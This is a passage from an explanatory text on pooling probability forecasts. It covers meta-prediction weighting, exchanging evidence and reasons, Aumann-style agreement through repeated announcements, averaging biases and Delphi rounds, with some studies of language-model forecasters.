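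Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, weight each person by the gap between their own forecast and their prediction of the average forecast. Suppose five people all expect an average of 58%. Four say 60%, so each has a weight of 2, and the fifth says 20%, which gives a weight of 38. The weighted average is 27%, while the simple average is 52%. The weighted average is a good forecast if the fifth person knows something important, but a very bad one if they misread the question.

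In a test with 459 people and 500 true-or-false science statements, the weighting's Brier score after extremizing by a factor of 2.5 was 0.062 better than that of the extremized simple average and 0.034 better than that of the extremized minimal pivot. It did not beat all its rivals on the easiest questions, where few people needed an expert's help. It also did worse than the other meta-prediction methods on the coins in Peker's comparison. When everyone's private sample is the same size, a large gap reflects an unusual sample rather than greater expertise.

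The same three researchers developed another weighting method in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (2022) to pick the right answer to a question rather than produce a probability.

### More than one extra question

*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (December 2025) examines how much a decision maker can guarantee by asking forecasters further questions. In its opening example, each forecaster knows one shared fact and one private fact, and the quantity they are forecasting is the sum of all the facts. Suppose three managers are forecasting a shop's sales relative to normal. The shared fact is worth +4 units, and their private facts are worth +1, +2 and −1. They forecast +5, +6 and +3, which average +4.7, but the correct total is +6.

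We can solve the problem by asking one manager one more question. If we ask the first manager to predict the second manager's forecast, the answer is +4, because the first manager has no reason to expect the second's private fact to be good or bad. Subtracting 4 from each forecast recovers the private facts, and adding them to the shared 4 gives +6. Without the extra question, no rule could guarantee a worthwhile improvement on the prior estimate as the group grew.

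The answer is exact because knowing one private fact here doesn't help predict another. The coin judges' private flips all came from the same coin, so each judge's own flips affected what they expected the others to answer. Their meta-predictions therefore fell between the estimate based on the shared evidence alone and their own estimates.

The paper proves that n well-chosen questions are enough to recover everything when any subset of n forecasters may share a fact. With only d questions in total, the best rule misses a share 1 − d/n of the possible improvement in the worst case, so five questions to a group of ten guarantee only half of it. Few people could reliably answer some of the questions, which require long chains of reasoning, such as what one forecaster expects another to expect a third to say.

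### Language models

A developer who pools language models can have them answer thousands of questions and count how often one model gives an answer when another does, so the developer doesn't need to ask the models to predict each other's answers. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond Majority Voting* and found that the surprisingly popular rule did worse than a majority vote.

In Ai and colleagues' simplest example, two models are always right and two guess at random between two answers. When both guessers vote against the good models, a majority vote is tied. The surprisingly popular rule picks the guessers' answer, because the good models always agree and so their agreement is expected. Ai and colleagues therefore reverse the calculation, comparing each answer's votes with the number expected if the other models had answered differently. This rule picks the correct answer.

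Their theory assumes that the models make independent errors and that every answer is equally likely beforehand, so the models share no misleading evidence for the surprisingly popular rule to correct. With four models from 2024, a majority vote scored 89.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The reversed rule scored 90.0%, and weighting each model by an accuracy estimated from its agreement with the others scored 90.4%. The gain was larger on questions where at least two models chose the same wrong answer, with the weighting raising accuracy from 17% to 25%.

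### When the second question misleads

People often assume that others think as they do. Robyn Dawes pointed out that this is partly rational, because a person's own opinion is a sample of what people think. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) builds on his argument, and the coin judges also used their own opinions as evidence of what others thought. But people who project too much make the gap between their own estimates and their predictions of others' estimates too small. If the coin judges had given meta-predictions halfway between the right ones and their own estimates, the minimal pivot would have moved the average only to 51%. If they had expected everyone to agree with them, the pivot would not have moved the average at all.

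Projection may help explain why the best step size varies so much. In *Neutral Pivoting*, the best step in hindsight was about 1.5 times the gap for coins when everyone had their own flips, but nearly eight times the gap for groceries. Weak private evidence would have the same effect, and we can't tell from the two answers alone which is responsible.

Mistaking shared evidence for private evidence is more dangerous. Suppose the factory forecasters have all read the newspaper article and found nothing else, but each believes that the others missed it. They each say 18% and expect the others to average 10%. The minimal pivot gives 26%, although the evidence supports only 18%.

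Pivoting magnifies random errors in both averages, and these errors are larger in small groups. Suppose every answer contains an independent error of about 10 points. With five people, this error typically makes the simple average miss by 4.5 points, the minimal pivot by 10 and the neutral pivot by 16. With 100 people, the figures are 1, 2.2 and 3.6. *Neutral Pivoting* finds that its method performs poorly in groups of about five.

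Pivoting can give negative probabilities for rare events. If a group's forecasts average 1% and its meta-predictions average 3%, the minimal pivot is −1%. Researchers usually replace such results with 0%, which doesn't help estimate a small risk. Pivoting on the log-odds scale would give 0.3%, but the experiments above did not test this.

Even when the outcome is decades away or nobody can ever check it, a group can immediately compare the meta-predictions with the actual average. The comparison shows who predicts other people well, but not that the pivoted figure is better than the average. Meta-predictions are also easy to manipulate. In a group of five, one person can raise the minimal pivot by 10 points by lowering their meta-prediction by 50. Rewarding accurate meta-predictions discourages this, and the group can do it without knowing the outcome.

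### A two-question form

Studies have used short questions such as "What is the average probability estimated by the other forecasters?", which Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, reproduce. A panel's organizer should also explain who the others are and what they have all read, since a wrong guess about this distorts the gap. Everyone should answer both questions before seeing anyone else's answers. The organizer can then publish the simple average next to the minimal pivot, and keep the neutral pivot for large groups that share much of their evidence. For a panel of ten on the factory, the form could read:

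1. What is the probability that the factory will close within the next twelve months? Use everything you know, and answer with a number from 0% to 100%.
2. The other nine members of the panel are answering question 1 without seeing your answer. They have all read the attached briefing, and some of them may know things that you don't. What do you expect the average of their nine answers to be? It can be higher than your own answer, lower or the same.

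## Exchanging evidence and reasons before pooling

The two-question form helps an organizer judge how much private evidence a panel holds, but it doesn't show what that evidence is. If the members can talk to one another, they can share what they know.

Eder's *Disagreement in a Group* describes two hosts who wonder whether Peter will come to their birthday party. One says 70% and the other 90%. In one version, each remembers Peter promising a year ago that he would come, and both know that he never breaks a promise. They doubt only their memories, so a second memory of the promise justifies a combined probability above 90%. In the other version, both heard him promise a few seconds ago, but they know that things sometimes prevent him from keeping his word. They have the same evidence and read it differently, so their compromise should lie between 70% and 90%. Only the hosts' reasons distinguish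 the two versions, because the probabilities they start with are the same.

### Counting each item once

The three factory forecasters all said 40%, although their combined evidence supported 86%. Suppose each of them now writes down the prior, every item of evidence they used and a rough likelihood ratio for each item. Someone merges the lists:

| Item | Who listed it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
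| Newspaper article | All three | 2 |
| Orders have stopped | First forecaster | 3 |
| Two managers have resigned | Second forecaster | 3 |
| The owner had the site valued | Third forecaster | 3 |

The group removes two of the three copies of the article, and the remaining ratios multiply to 54. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:9 by 54 gives 6:1, or 86%, and no one has to estimate a correlation or guess the baseline.

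The lists can also reveal overlap between items that look different. Suppose the managers resigned partly because they saw that orders had stopped. The group should then ask how much more likely the resignations are at a factory that will close than at one that won't, given that orders have stopped at both. If they are 1.5 times as likely instead of 3 times, the evidence supports odds of 3:1 that the factory will close, or a probability of 75%.

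Unlike averaging, itemizing multiplies errors in the ratios. If each private item should have a ratio of only 2, the evidence supports 64%, not 86%. People may well overrate items they found themselves, so every member should rate every item.

### What remains after a full exchange

Forecasters who have all the evidence can still disagree about the prior and about what an item shows. Suppose the second forecaster thinks that only one factory in twenty closes, and the third now thinks that owners routinely have sites valued, so the valuation has a likelihood ratio of 1.

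| Forecaster | Prior | Combined likelihood ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 54 | 86% |
| Second | 5% | 54 | 74% |
| Third | 10% | 18 | 67% |

The arithmetic mean is 75%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 76%. Either is now defensible, because the forecasters have the same evidence and differ only in judgment, so averaging no longer dilutes anyone's private evidence. As we saw earlier, geometric pooling has an advantage when people share the same information, but here the choice hardly matters.

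Eder proposes a method with the same two steps. The group first combines everyone's evidence, counting shared items once. It then takes a weighted average of the members' "reasoning commitments", the probabilities each would give on any possible body of evidence, and applies this average to the combined evidence. The weights can reflect skill in interpreting evidence separately from skill in gathering it. For example, a theoretical physicist might trust an experimenter's data but not the experimenter's conclusions, a distinction that is lost when only the two people's final credences are averaged.

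Eder averages before updating, which with linear pooling can give a different answer from averaging afterwards. Eder also assumes that all the reported evidence is true. A real group has to ask whether the person reporting the evidence is reliable, and lower the ratio if it has doubts.

### The evidence-first method

In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (*Philosophers' Imprint*, 2025), Babic, Gaba and colleagues go further and argue that groups should combine evidence instead of credences wherever they can. This approach, which they call the evidence-first method, produces a full probability distribution for an unknown proportion, such as how often a coin lands heads. The group can read any single probability off that distribution.

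One of their reasons is that you can't tell from a credence how much evidence it rests on. Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10, so both estimate 30% for the next toss. Their average is also 30%, but it could rest on 10, 100 or 110 tosses. If the next ten tosses all land heads, a person relying on the 10 tosses should move to 65%, while a group relying on all 110 should move only to 36%. The authors call a credence's resistance to new evidence its resilience, and a group that will go on learning needs to know it.

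The method also handles correlation, by counting the overlap directly. In the paper's main example, a hiring committee of two wants to know how likely a television developer's next show is to succeed. Both start by treating every success rate as equally likely. Ahmed knows of eight shows, six of them successful, and says 70%. Beatrice also knows of eight, but only two succeeded, and she says 30%. The right answer depends on which shows they have in common:

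| Shows that both know | Distinct successes and failures | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 and 8 | 50% |
| Two failures | 8 and 6 | 56% |
| Two successes | 6 and 8 | 44% |

The second row is the paper's case, where the average of 50% is too low because two of the failures appear in both people's figures.

When people can't disclose their evidence, Babic and colleagues use the same model to work out which combined probabilities are possible. If two people have equally large samples and both say 50%, their combined evidence could support anything from 33% to 67%. It would support 33% if they saw the same successes but entirely different failures.

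Most forecasting evidence is not as easy to count as tosses or television shows, and two people may disagree about where one argument ends and the next begins. For questions like the factory's closure, likelihood ratios serve the same purpose more crudely, and they don't provide the full distribution.

### One minute of discussion

In practice, groups exchange reasons by talking, and few write down likelihood ratios. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested group discussion with 5,180 people in the audience of an event in Buenos Aires. Each person first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, including one about the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, each person answered all eight again alone.

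The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial answers. On the four questions that nobody discussed, second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement. The groups' answers were also more accurate than the results of seven simple formulas, including the median and a confidence-weighted average, applied to the members' first answers. In a follow-up, 100 students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of what they had done.

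A single group's answer was no better than the average answer of five people who hadn't talked. The benefit appeared only when the researchers averaged several groups' answers. Discussion made answers less biased but also pulled groups in different directions, and averaging across groups cancels those differences. A mean of 1,400 separate guesses keeps any error the guessers share.

Wild guesses can shift a mean a lot, so the whole crowd's median might have been harder to beat. Some people also partly knew the answers to the questions or could work them out, which isn't true of most forecasts.

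Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, argue that discussion should help most when members hold different pieces of relevant evidence. Three Chicago students who use different train lines can learn from one another how many stations the network has, but three people looking at the same jar of beans have little to exchange, as do three people who know nothing about the subject.

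### Teams in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project tested discussion on real forecasts. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of others' forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25 who could exchange news and reasons. The table shows first-year Brier scores for people without training in probability, halved to match the modern scale. (Halving is exact only for yes/no questions, which most of these were.)

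| Condition | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.150 |
| Team | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.110 |

Seeing other people's numbers helped forecasters a little. Team members did no better in the first week than people who saw only those numbers, but they were well ahead by the last week, as we would expect if they were passing on evidence as it arrived. People who commented more also tended to forecast more accurately.

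These are average scores for individuals. They suggest that members learned from their teams, but they don't show that a team's pooled forecast beats the pooled forecast of the same number of people working alone. Pooling the solo forecasts would also include all of those people's evidence, but would give it too little weight. The teams also had extra training in how to work together, so exchanging reasons may not explain all of the difference in scores.

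A later reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, estimated each person's underlying forecasting ability and found that the effects of teams and training on ability shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed after controlling for other variables. Mellers and colleagues had already adjusted for when people forecast and how often they updated, and still found that teams helped. The two analyses partly measure different things, because a teammate who passes on a news report improves a person's forecast without making them more skilled. Still, the size of the team effect is uncertain.

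*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* analysed forecasting teams' conversations and found that cooperative teams forecast more accurately, as did teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities. This doesn't prove that the habits caused the accuracy, because good forecasters may already talk that way.

### AI forecasters that read each other's reasons

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran a similar test of language models on 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament. In groups of three, the models forecast each question separately, then read one another's forecasts and reasoning and forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others contained three copies of one model. The table gives the logarithmic score of each group's median forecast, where lower is better.

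| Group | Background information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Only the change in the second row, an improvement of about 4%, was statistically significant (p = 0.017). This is weak evidence because the study made four comparisons without adjusting for their number, and the simplest adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125. The pattern is still plausible, because copies of one model probably make the same mistakes and so have little to correct in each other's reasoning.

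The experiment couldn't show whether models pool private evidence well, because the background information didn't measurably improve the first forecasts and so there was nothing useful to pool. We also can't tell whether the numbers or the reasons helped, because the models saw both together.

How much an exchange of reasons helps may also depend on the forecasters' ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied human and AI judges of debates, including panels of three or four people, and reports that only the humans used the debates to correct themselves. A developer who lets weak models exchange arguments should therefore check that their forecasts are more accurate after the exchange than before it.

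### What discussion costs

After people have talked, their agreement is no longer separate evidence. If the factory forecasters exchange everything and all say 86%, the pooled probability is 86%. Someone who didn't know about the discussion and multiplied the three forecasters' updates from the 18% baseline would get odds of more than 4,000:1.

The same mistake is easier to make when only some members have talked. Suppose the first two forecasters compare notes and both move to 67%, while the third stays at 40%. Treating the pair as one forecaster gives the correct 86%, while treating all three as separate sources gives 98%. In the Buenos Aires experiment, drawing people's revised answers from different groups reduced the error by 26% on average, compared with drawing the same number from people who had talked to each other.

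Some expertise is hard to put into words. An engineer who has visited dozens of failing factories may sense that another factory is in trouble without being able to say why. A group that counts only stated reasons will lose this evidence. The group can instead list the engineer's impression as a separate item, but it should first check whether the impression comes from something already on the list. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the impression would raise the factory's odds from 6:1 to 9:1, or 90%.

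Groups also tend to neglect the information that only one member has, as Mellers and colleagues note from earlier research.

### Estimate, discuss, revise

Structured protocols are meant to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting the pressure to conform. Hemming describes one, IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. Experts study the problem separately and give private estimates, see the group's estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and then give second, anonymous estimates, which the organizer combines. Hemming and four colleagues tried the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants working remotely in eight groups. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports that the protocol was practical and cost-effective.

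A panel that wants to count its evidence properly can add itemized lists to this protocol:

1. Each member privately records a prior, a current probability, and the items of evidence behind it, for and against, with a source and a rough likelihood ratio for each.
2. Each member marks the items that the others probably lack. Hastie and colleagues gave their discussion groups a similar instruction.
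3. The organizer merges the lists, strikes out duplicates and puts items with a common source next to each other.
4. The group discusses the list, starting with items that only one person has.
5. Each member privately rates every item, allowing for the items above it, and gives a new probability.
6. The organizer multiplies the group's typical prior odds by its typical ratio for each item and compares the result with the new probabilities. If they are far apart, the organizer asks which items people doubt or what is missing from the list.
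7. The organizer takes the geometric mean of the odds of the final probabilities, without extremizing, and publishes it with the first-round figures and the list.

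## Exchanging only probabilities, round after round

Writing out evidence takes time, and some forecasters can't or won't disclose theirs. They can still announce their probabilities, revise them after hearing each other's, and announce them again. In principle this can work very well, because a probability is a clue to the evidence behind it.

Suppose the three factory forecasters all know that the shared evidence supports 18%, and that any other evidence each of them has is separate. They speak in turn, and the first says 40%. The second infers that the first has private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which is what it takes to move from 18% to 40%, combines this with their own item, and says 67%. The third does the same and says 86%. When the first two speak again, they also say 86%, which is what all the evidence supports, although nobody has mentioned the orders, the resignations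 or the valuation.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with the same prior must give an event the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge, however different their evidence is. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can make their probabilities common knowledge by announcing them.

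It is not enough for each person to know the other's probability. Suppose a ball is drawn at random from nine numbered 1 to 9. Clara learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Daniel learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or 9. Each knows the other's three groups but not which one the other was told. Both estimate the probability that the number is either 3 or 4. The number is 1, so Clara gives a probability of 1/3 and Daniel gives 1/2.

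Each can work out the other's probability before anyone speaks. Clara knows Daniel's group is 1–4. Daniel knows Clara's group is 1–3 or 4–6, and she would give 1/3 in either case. But Daniel can't tell whether Clara knows his probability. If the number were 4, she would think his group might be 5–8, in which case he would give 0%.

In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two ideal reasoners with a common prior will eventually agree if they keep taking turns announcing their probabilities, as long as the number of possible states is finite. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different probability.

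| Announcement | Newly ruled out | Numbers an outsider still thinks possible |
|---|---|---|
| Clara: 33% | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0% | 1–6 |
| Daniel: 50% | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0% | 1–4 |
| Clara: 33% | 4, where she would have said 100% | 1–3 |
| Daniel: 33% | Nothing | 1–3 |

Daniel changes his probability when Clara repeats her 33%. If the number had been 4, his 50% would have ruled out 5 and 6 for her, and she would have been certain. Since she still says 33%, he can tell that the number isn't 4. They end at 33%, which is what their combined evidence supports, while the average of their first answers is 42%.

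The proof of the theorem starts with all the states that remain possible given what is common knowledge. These states consist of whole groups that Clara could have been told about, and her probability must be the same in each group because it is common knowledge. The probability of the event over all these states is an average of her probabilities in the groups, so it equals that same number. The same reasoning applies to Daniel's groups. Since the event has only one probability over these states, his probability must equal hers.

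Further rounds can also reveal how much evidence a forecast rests on. In a simplified version of an example from Aumann, two people start with no view about a coin's bias, and each tosses it privately. Each makes either one toss or four, with equal probability, and doesn't tell the other how many. One gets three heads in four tosses, and the other tosses once and gets tails. They then announce, at the same time, their probabilities that the next toss will be heads.

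| Round | Person with four tosses | Person with one toss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 33% |
| Second | 55% | 52% |
| Third | 57% | 57% |

The first person would also have said 67% after just one toss landing heads. But with so little evidence, they would have moved further on hearing 33%, to 48% instead of 55%. The second-round answers therefore reveal both sample sizes. Three heads in five tosses support the final 57%, whereas averaging the first answers gives 50%.

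### The common prior

All this depends on the forecasters having the same prior and knowing that they do. If the second factory forecaster privately thinks that one factory in twenty closes, instead of one in ten, their first answer will be 24%. The others will infer that this forecaster's private evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, when it is really 3. Combining it with their own two items, they will reach 74% instead of 86%. Exchanging reasons would have exposed the difference in priors, which can't be detected from the probabilities alone.

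Aumann recognised that people who respect each other's opinions often continue to disagree, and that this might count against the assumption of a common prior. But he thought such disagreement was inconclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic errors in using the evidence.

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives an argument for common priors. If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as their schooling. They had the same prior before that influence, so we could treat their schooling as evidence that each has received. If we trace their differences back far enough, we reach their genes, and each person then has to explain why the prior they happened to be born with deserves more trust than someone else's. This is a good reason not to be too attached to one's own prior, but it doesn't give a panel a shared prior to calculate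 with.

### Agreement that leaves evidence out

Even ideal reasoners can agree without combining their evidence. In the earlier example, two people each see one fair coin and want to know whether the coins match. Both say 50% and learn nothing from each other's answer, so they stay at 50% in every later round, although they would be certain if they told each other what they saw. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this a false consensus in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*.

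The example works only if the coins are exactly fair. If each lands heads 51% of the time, a person who sees heads says 51% and a person who sees tails says 49%. Either answer reveals which side the person saw, so both people can then work out whether the coins match. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, an online review of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's paper of the same name, makes this point with slightly unfair dice and notes that exact ties are rare in a mathematical sense. But people round their probabilities, and if both round to the nearest five percentage points, they both say 50% and again learn nothing from each other.

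A second example in the review concerns overlapping evidence. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. It is tossed twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two tosses, chosen at random and independently. Each knows which toss they saw but not which the other saw. Both see heads, so both give a 90% probability that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces this, Benjamin moves to 94%, and she then does the same.

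Both are now at 94% and have nothing more to learn from each other's probabilities. Sharing their evidence would move them both to 90% if they had seen the same toss, or to 99% if they had seen different ones. Whether they saw the same toss is a matching-coins question, since each knows half of the answer and neither half is informative alone. With only probabilities to exchange, they can do no better than average over the possible overlap, as a decision maker who doesn't know the overlap would.

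### When agreement implies accuracy

In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) found a condition that rules out agreements like these. Like Neyman and Roughgarden, they require evidence to have diminishing returns, meaning that one person's evidence is never worth more to someone who already has the other's. This must hold at the start and after any conversation that narrows down what each person may have seen. The matching coins violate this condition too, because seeing one coin is useful only to someone who has seen the other.

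Under this condition, two people who nearly agree must both be close to what their combined evidence supports. Let ε be the average squared distance between their estimates and the midpoint of the two. The average squared error of each estimate, compared with what all the evidence supports, is then at most

10 × ε^(1/3)

This guarantee is loose. To ensure a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points, the two would have to agree to within a hundredth of a point. So the theorem is more useful for identifying when agreement can mislead than for judging how accurate a particular agreement is.

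Kong and Schoenebeck prove a similar result for any number of people whose evidence is independent given the outcome, as in the factory example. They measure how much an outsider who had heard the whole conversation would still learn from each person's private evidence. When evidence is independent in this way, the outsider would learn no more from everyone's evidence together than the sum of what they would learn from each person's alone. If n people each have at most ε left to contribute, the group is missing at most nε. The matching coins are independent of each other, but not once we know whether they match, so the result doesn't apply to them.

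*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) weakens the requirements further. Its two parties see different data about a long series of cases and exchange only predictions. The main condition is that whenever a rule using both parties' data could beat a constant guess, some rule using only one party's data could beat it too, even if only slightly. The paper also proves, with no assumption about the prior, that once two ideal Bayesians agree, they are at least as accurate as the best linear formula that uses both people's data. For the matching coins, no linear formula does better than always saying 50%, so the result doesn't guarantee anything better than that.

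### How many rounds it takes

Agreement might be of little practical use if it took a lifetime of conversation. Aaronson suspected as much, but proved that two ideal reasoners will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1/(δε²)

messages. For agreement to within 10 points with 90% probability, this is 1,000 messages, and for agreement to within 25 points with 75% probability it is 64. The limit does not depend on how much the two people know. The reason is that a calibrated estimate varies more from case to case as it uses more evidence. Each message sent while they still disagree adds at least δε² to the average square of the estimate, and this average can't exceed 1.

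A thousand messages is still far too many for a panel, although many conversations would end sooner. In some of Aaronson's examples, people who repeatedly announce their probabilities need nearly 1/ε² messages, while a different procedure needs only two. His bound also guarantees only that the two people will approximately agree at some point in the conversation, and they may disagree again later.

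*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies agreement about which action to take. In some of its examples, agents immediately agree on an action that is worth very little, although a short exchange of well-chosen messages would have led to a good one. In others, lasting agreement takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations each agent could have made, even though an agent with 1,000 possible observations could send its observation in ten bits.

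People don't need to be perfect Bayesians for the process to work. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayes' rule with a form of calibration that depends on what the other party has just said. For example, when a doctor says 30% and a model replies with 60%, the event should happen in 60% of such cases. When both parties meet this standard, they agree about as quickly as Aaronson's ideal reasoners, and their final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones. A hospital with thousands of past cases could train a model to meet the standard, but a panel forecasting a one-off event could not.

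### Probabilities instead of verdicts

People often tell each other only whether they think something will happen. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows how much evidence this can lose. In one example, three fair coins each count as +1 or −1. The probability of an event starts at 50%. The first coin moves it up or down by 20 points, the product of the first two coins by 15 points, and the product of all three by 10 points. Alice sees the first and third coins, and Bob sees the second.

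Suppose the coins are +1, −1 and +1. All three together support 50 + 20 − 15 − 10, or 45%.

| Speaker | Probability | Verdict if they exchange only verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70% | Likely |
| Bob | 55% | Likely |
| Alice | 45% | Likely |

When Alice and Bob exchange probabilities, Alice can work out from Bob's 55% how his coin landed, and she reaches the correct answer. If they exchanged verdicts instead, Bob would say "likely" whichever way his coin had landed, so Alice would never learn the result. The final verdict would be wrong in a quarter of all cases.

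The messages don't have to be precise, but they have to show what is new. Aaronson proves that people can reach agreement about as quickly by saying only "high", "low" or "medium", if they compare their probability with the one an outsider would give after hearing the conversation so far. Bob could have revealed his coin just by saying that his probability was lower than Alice's 70%.

Probabilities can mislead if the speaker is biased. Suppose Bob tends to defer to the previous speaker and says 71% when he would otherwise have said 55%. An unbiased Bob could only have said 55% or 85% after Alice's 70%, so Alice takes 71% to mean 85%, the nearer of the two. She therefore misreads his coin and ends at 95%.

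Shi and colleagues found that this kind of bias matters for language models too. When pretrained models worked together on mazes that each model could see only in part, stating probabilities often worked no better than proposing moves. Correcting the stated probabilities for bias consistently improved the models' decisions.

### Averaging with each other

An ideal reasoner who announces a probability should expect the listener's new probability to equal it on average. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. She should expect Bob to move to about 90%, perhaps a little above or below depending on what else he knows, though few people enter an argument expecting this.

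A common model of what people do instead comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who described it in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to. Here is how repeated averaging compares with ideal updating in the examples so far:

| Example | First answers | Repeated averaging | Ideal updating | Sharing all the evidence |
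|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain road | 20%, 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Numbered ball | 33%, 50% | 42% | 33% | 33% |
| Factory | 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 86% | 86% |
| Same toss or different tosses | 90%, 90% | 90% | 94% | 90% or 99% |
| Matching coins | 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% or 100% |

In larger groups, repeated averaging also counts some people's evidence more than once. Suppose Bea talks to both Al and Cy, who don't talk to each other, and each person averages their own opinion equally with those they hear. After one round, Bea's original opinion makes up a third of her new one, half of Al's and half of Cy's. In the second round she hears it back from both of them, so its share of her opinion rises to 4/9. Over further rounds, all three opinions converge on an average in which Bea's original opinion counts for 3/7 and the others' for 2/7 each.

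The distortion grows with the number of people connected to the central person. If ten people talk only to Bea, her original opinion ends up with 35% of the group's weight, although an equal share among eleven people would be 9%. A rumour or a well-connected commentator can gain influence in the same way.

Kong and Schoenebeck call this correlation neglect, because people who update this way don't consider how their neighbours' information is linked. People could avoid it by asking where each opinion came from, but DeGroot's rule uses only the current opinions.

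### Laboratory experiments

The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people make this mistake. In their experiment, four computers each generated an independent estimate of an unknown number. Participants saw the first estimate and three reports, each the average of the first estimate and one of the others. They knew how the reports were calculated, so they could work out all four estimates.

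If the original estimates are 40, 10, 20 and 10, for example, participants see 40, 25, 30 and 25. The numbers they see average 30, while the original estimates average 20, because the first estimate gets a weight of 5/8 instead of the 1/4 it should have. Many participants relied too heavily on the first estimate, while others allowed for the repetition. Directing people's attention to the original estimates made a large difference, which suggests that many could do the arithmetic but hadn't noticed they needed to.

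Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page tested the announcement process in an experiment published in 1990. Participants who each had some private information reported their beliefs, saw a public summary of everyone's reports, and then revised. Their behavior roughly matched the theory, but they pooled less of their information than ideal reasoners would have. Real exchanges of this kind therefore seem to fall between averaging and ideal updating.

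### Estimates that others can see

Stock analysts and amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings on the website Estimize. *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (Greenbaum, 2019) describes a study by the economists Zhi Da and Xing Huang of what happened when users could see each other's estimates before giving their own. The site's average then beat the Wall Street consensus nearly 57% of the time, compared with 64% when users couldn't see the other estimates. The research included experiments that randomly varied what users could see, so differences between the companies are unlikely to explain the whole result.

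Seeing other estimates made individual users more accurate but their average less accurate. For example, suppose the first of ten users guesses 10 cents too high, and the others' errors cancel out. If nobody sees the first estimate, the average is 1 cent too high. If each of the other nine moves halfway towards it, the average is 5.5 cents too high. The nine may still be more accurate individually, because moving towards another estimate can reduce the large random errors in their own.

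Da and Huang found that this copying did the most harm when influential users posted early. Estimize began hiding other people's estimates until users had posted their own. The 57% and 64% figures measure how often the average beat Wall Street, not by how much, but they are good evidence for collecting first answers privately before pooling forecasts.

### Delphi rounds without reasons

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. In some versions they also receive information or reasons, as in the protocols described earlier, but in others they see only the numbers.

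In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) tested the second kind with 52 students. The students answered five questions ten times each, and between rounds they saw only how other participants had answered. A right answer earned ten tokens, a wrong answer earned none and "I am not sure" earned six, so choosing an answer had the higher expected reward only when a student was more than 60% confident in it.

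| First answer | Share correct in the last round |
|---|---|
| Correct | About 90% |
| Not sure | About 50% |
| Incorrect | About 25% |

Most of the learning came from students who had admitted they didn't know. Confident mistakes were harder to correct, and groups did badly on questions that led many people to the same tempting wrong answer. The feedback could show how popular that answer was but not why it was wrong. These were quiz and logic questions, so we can learn little about forecasts from the exact shares.

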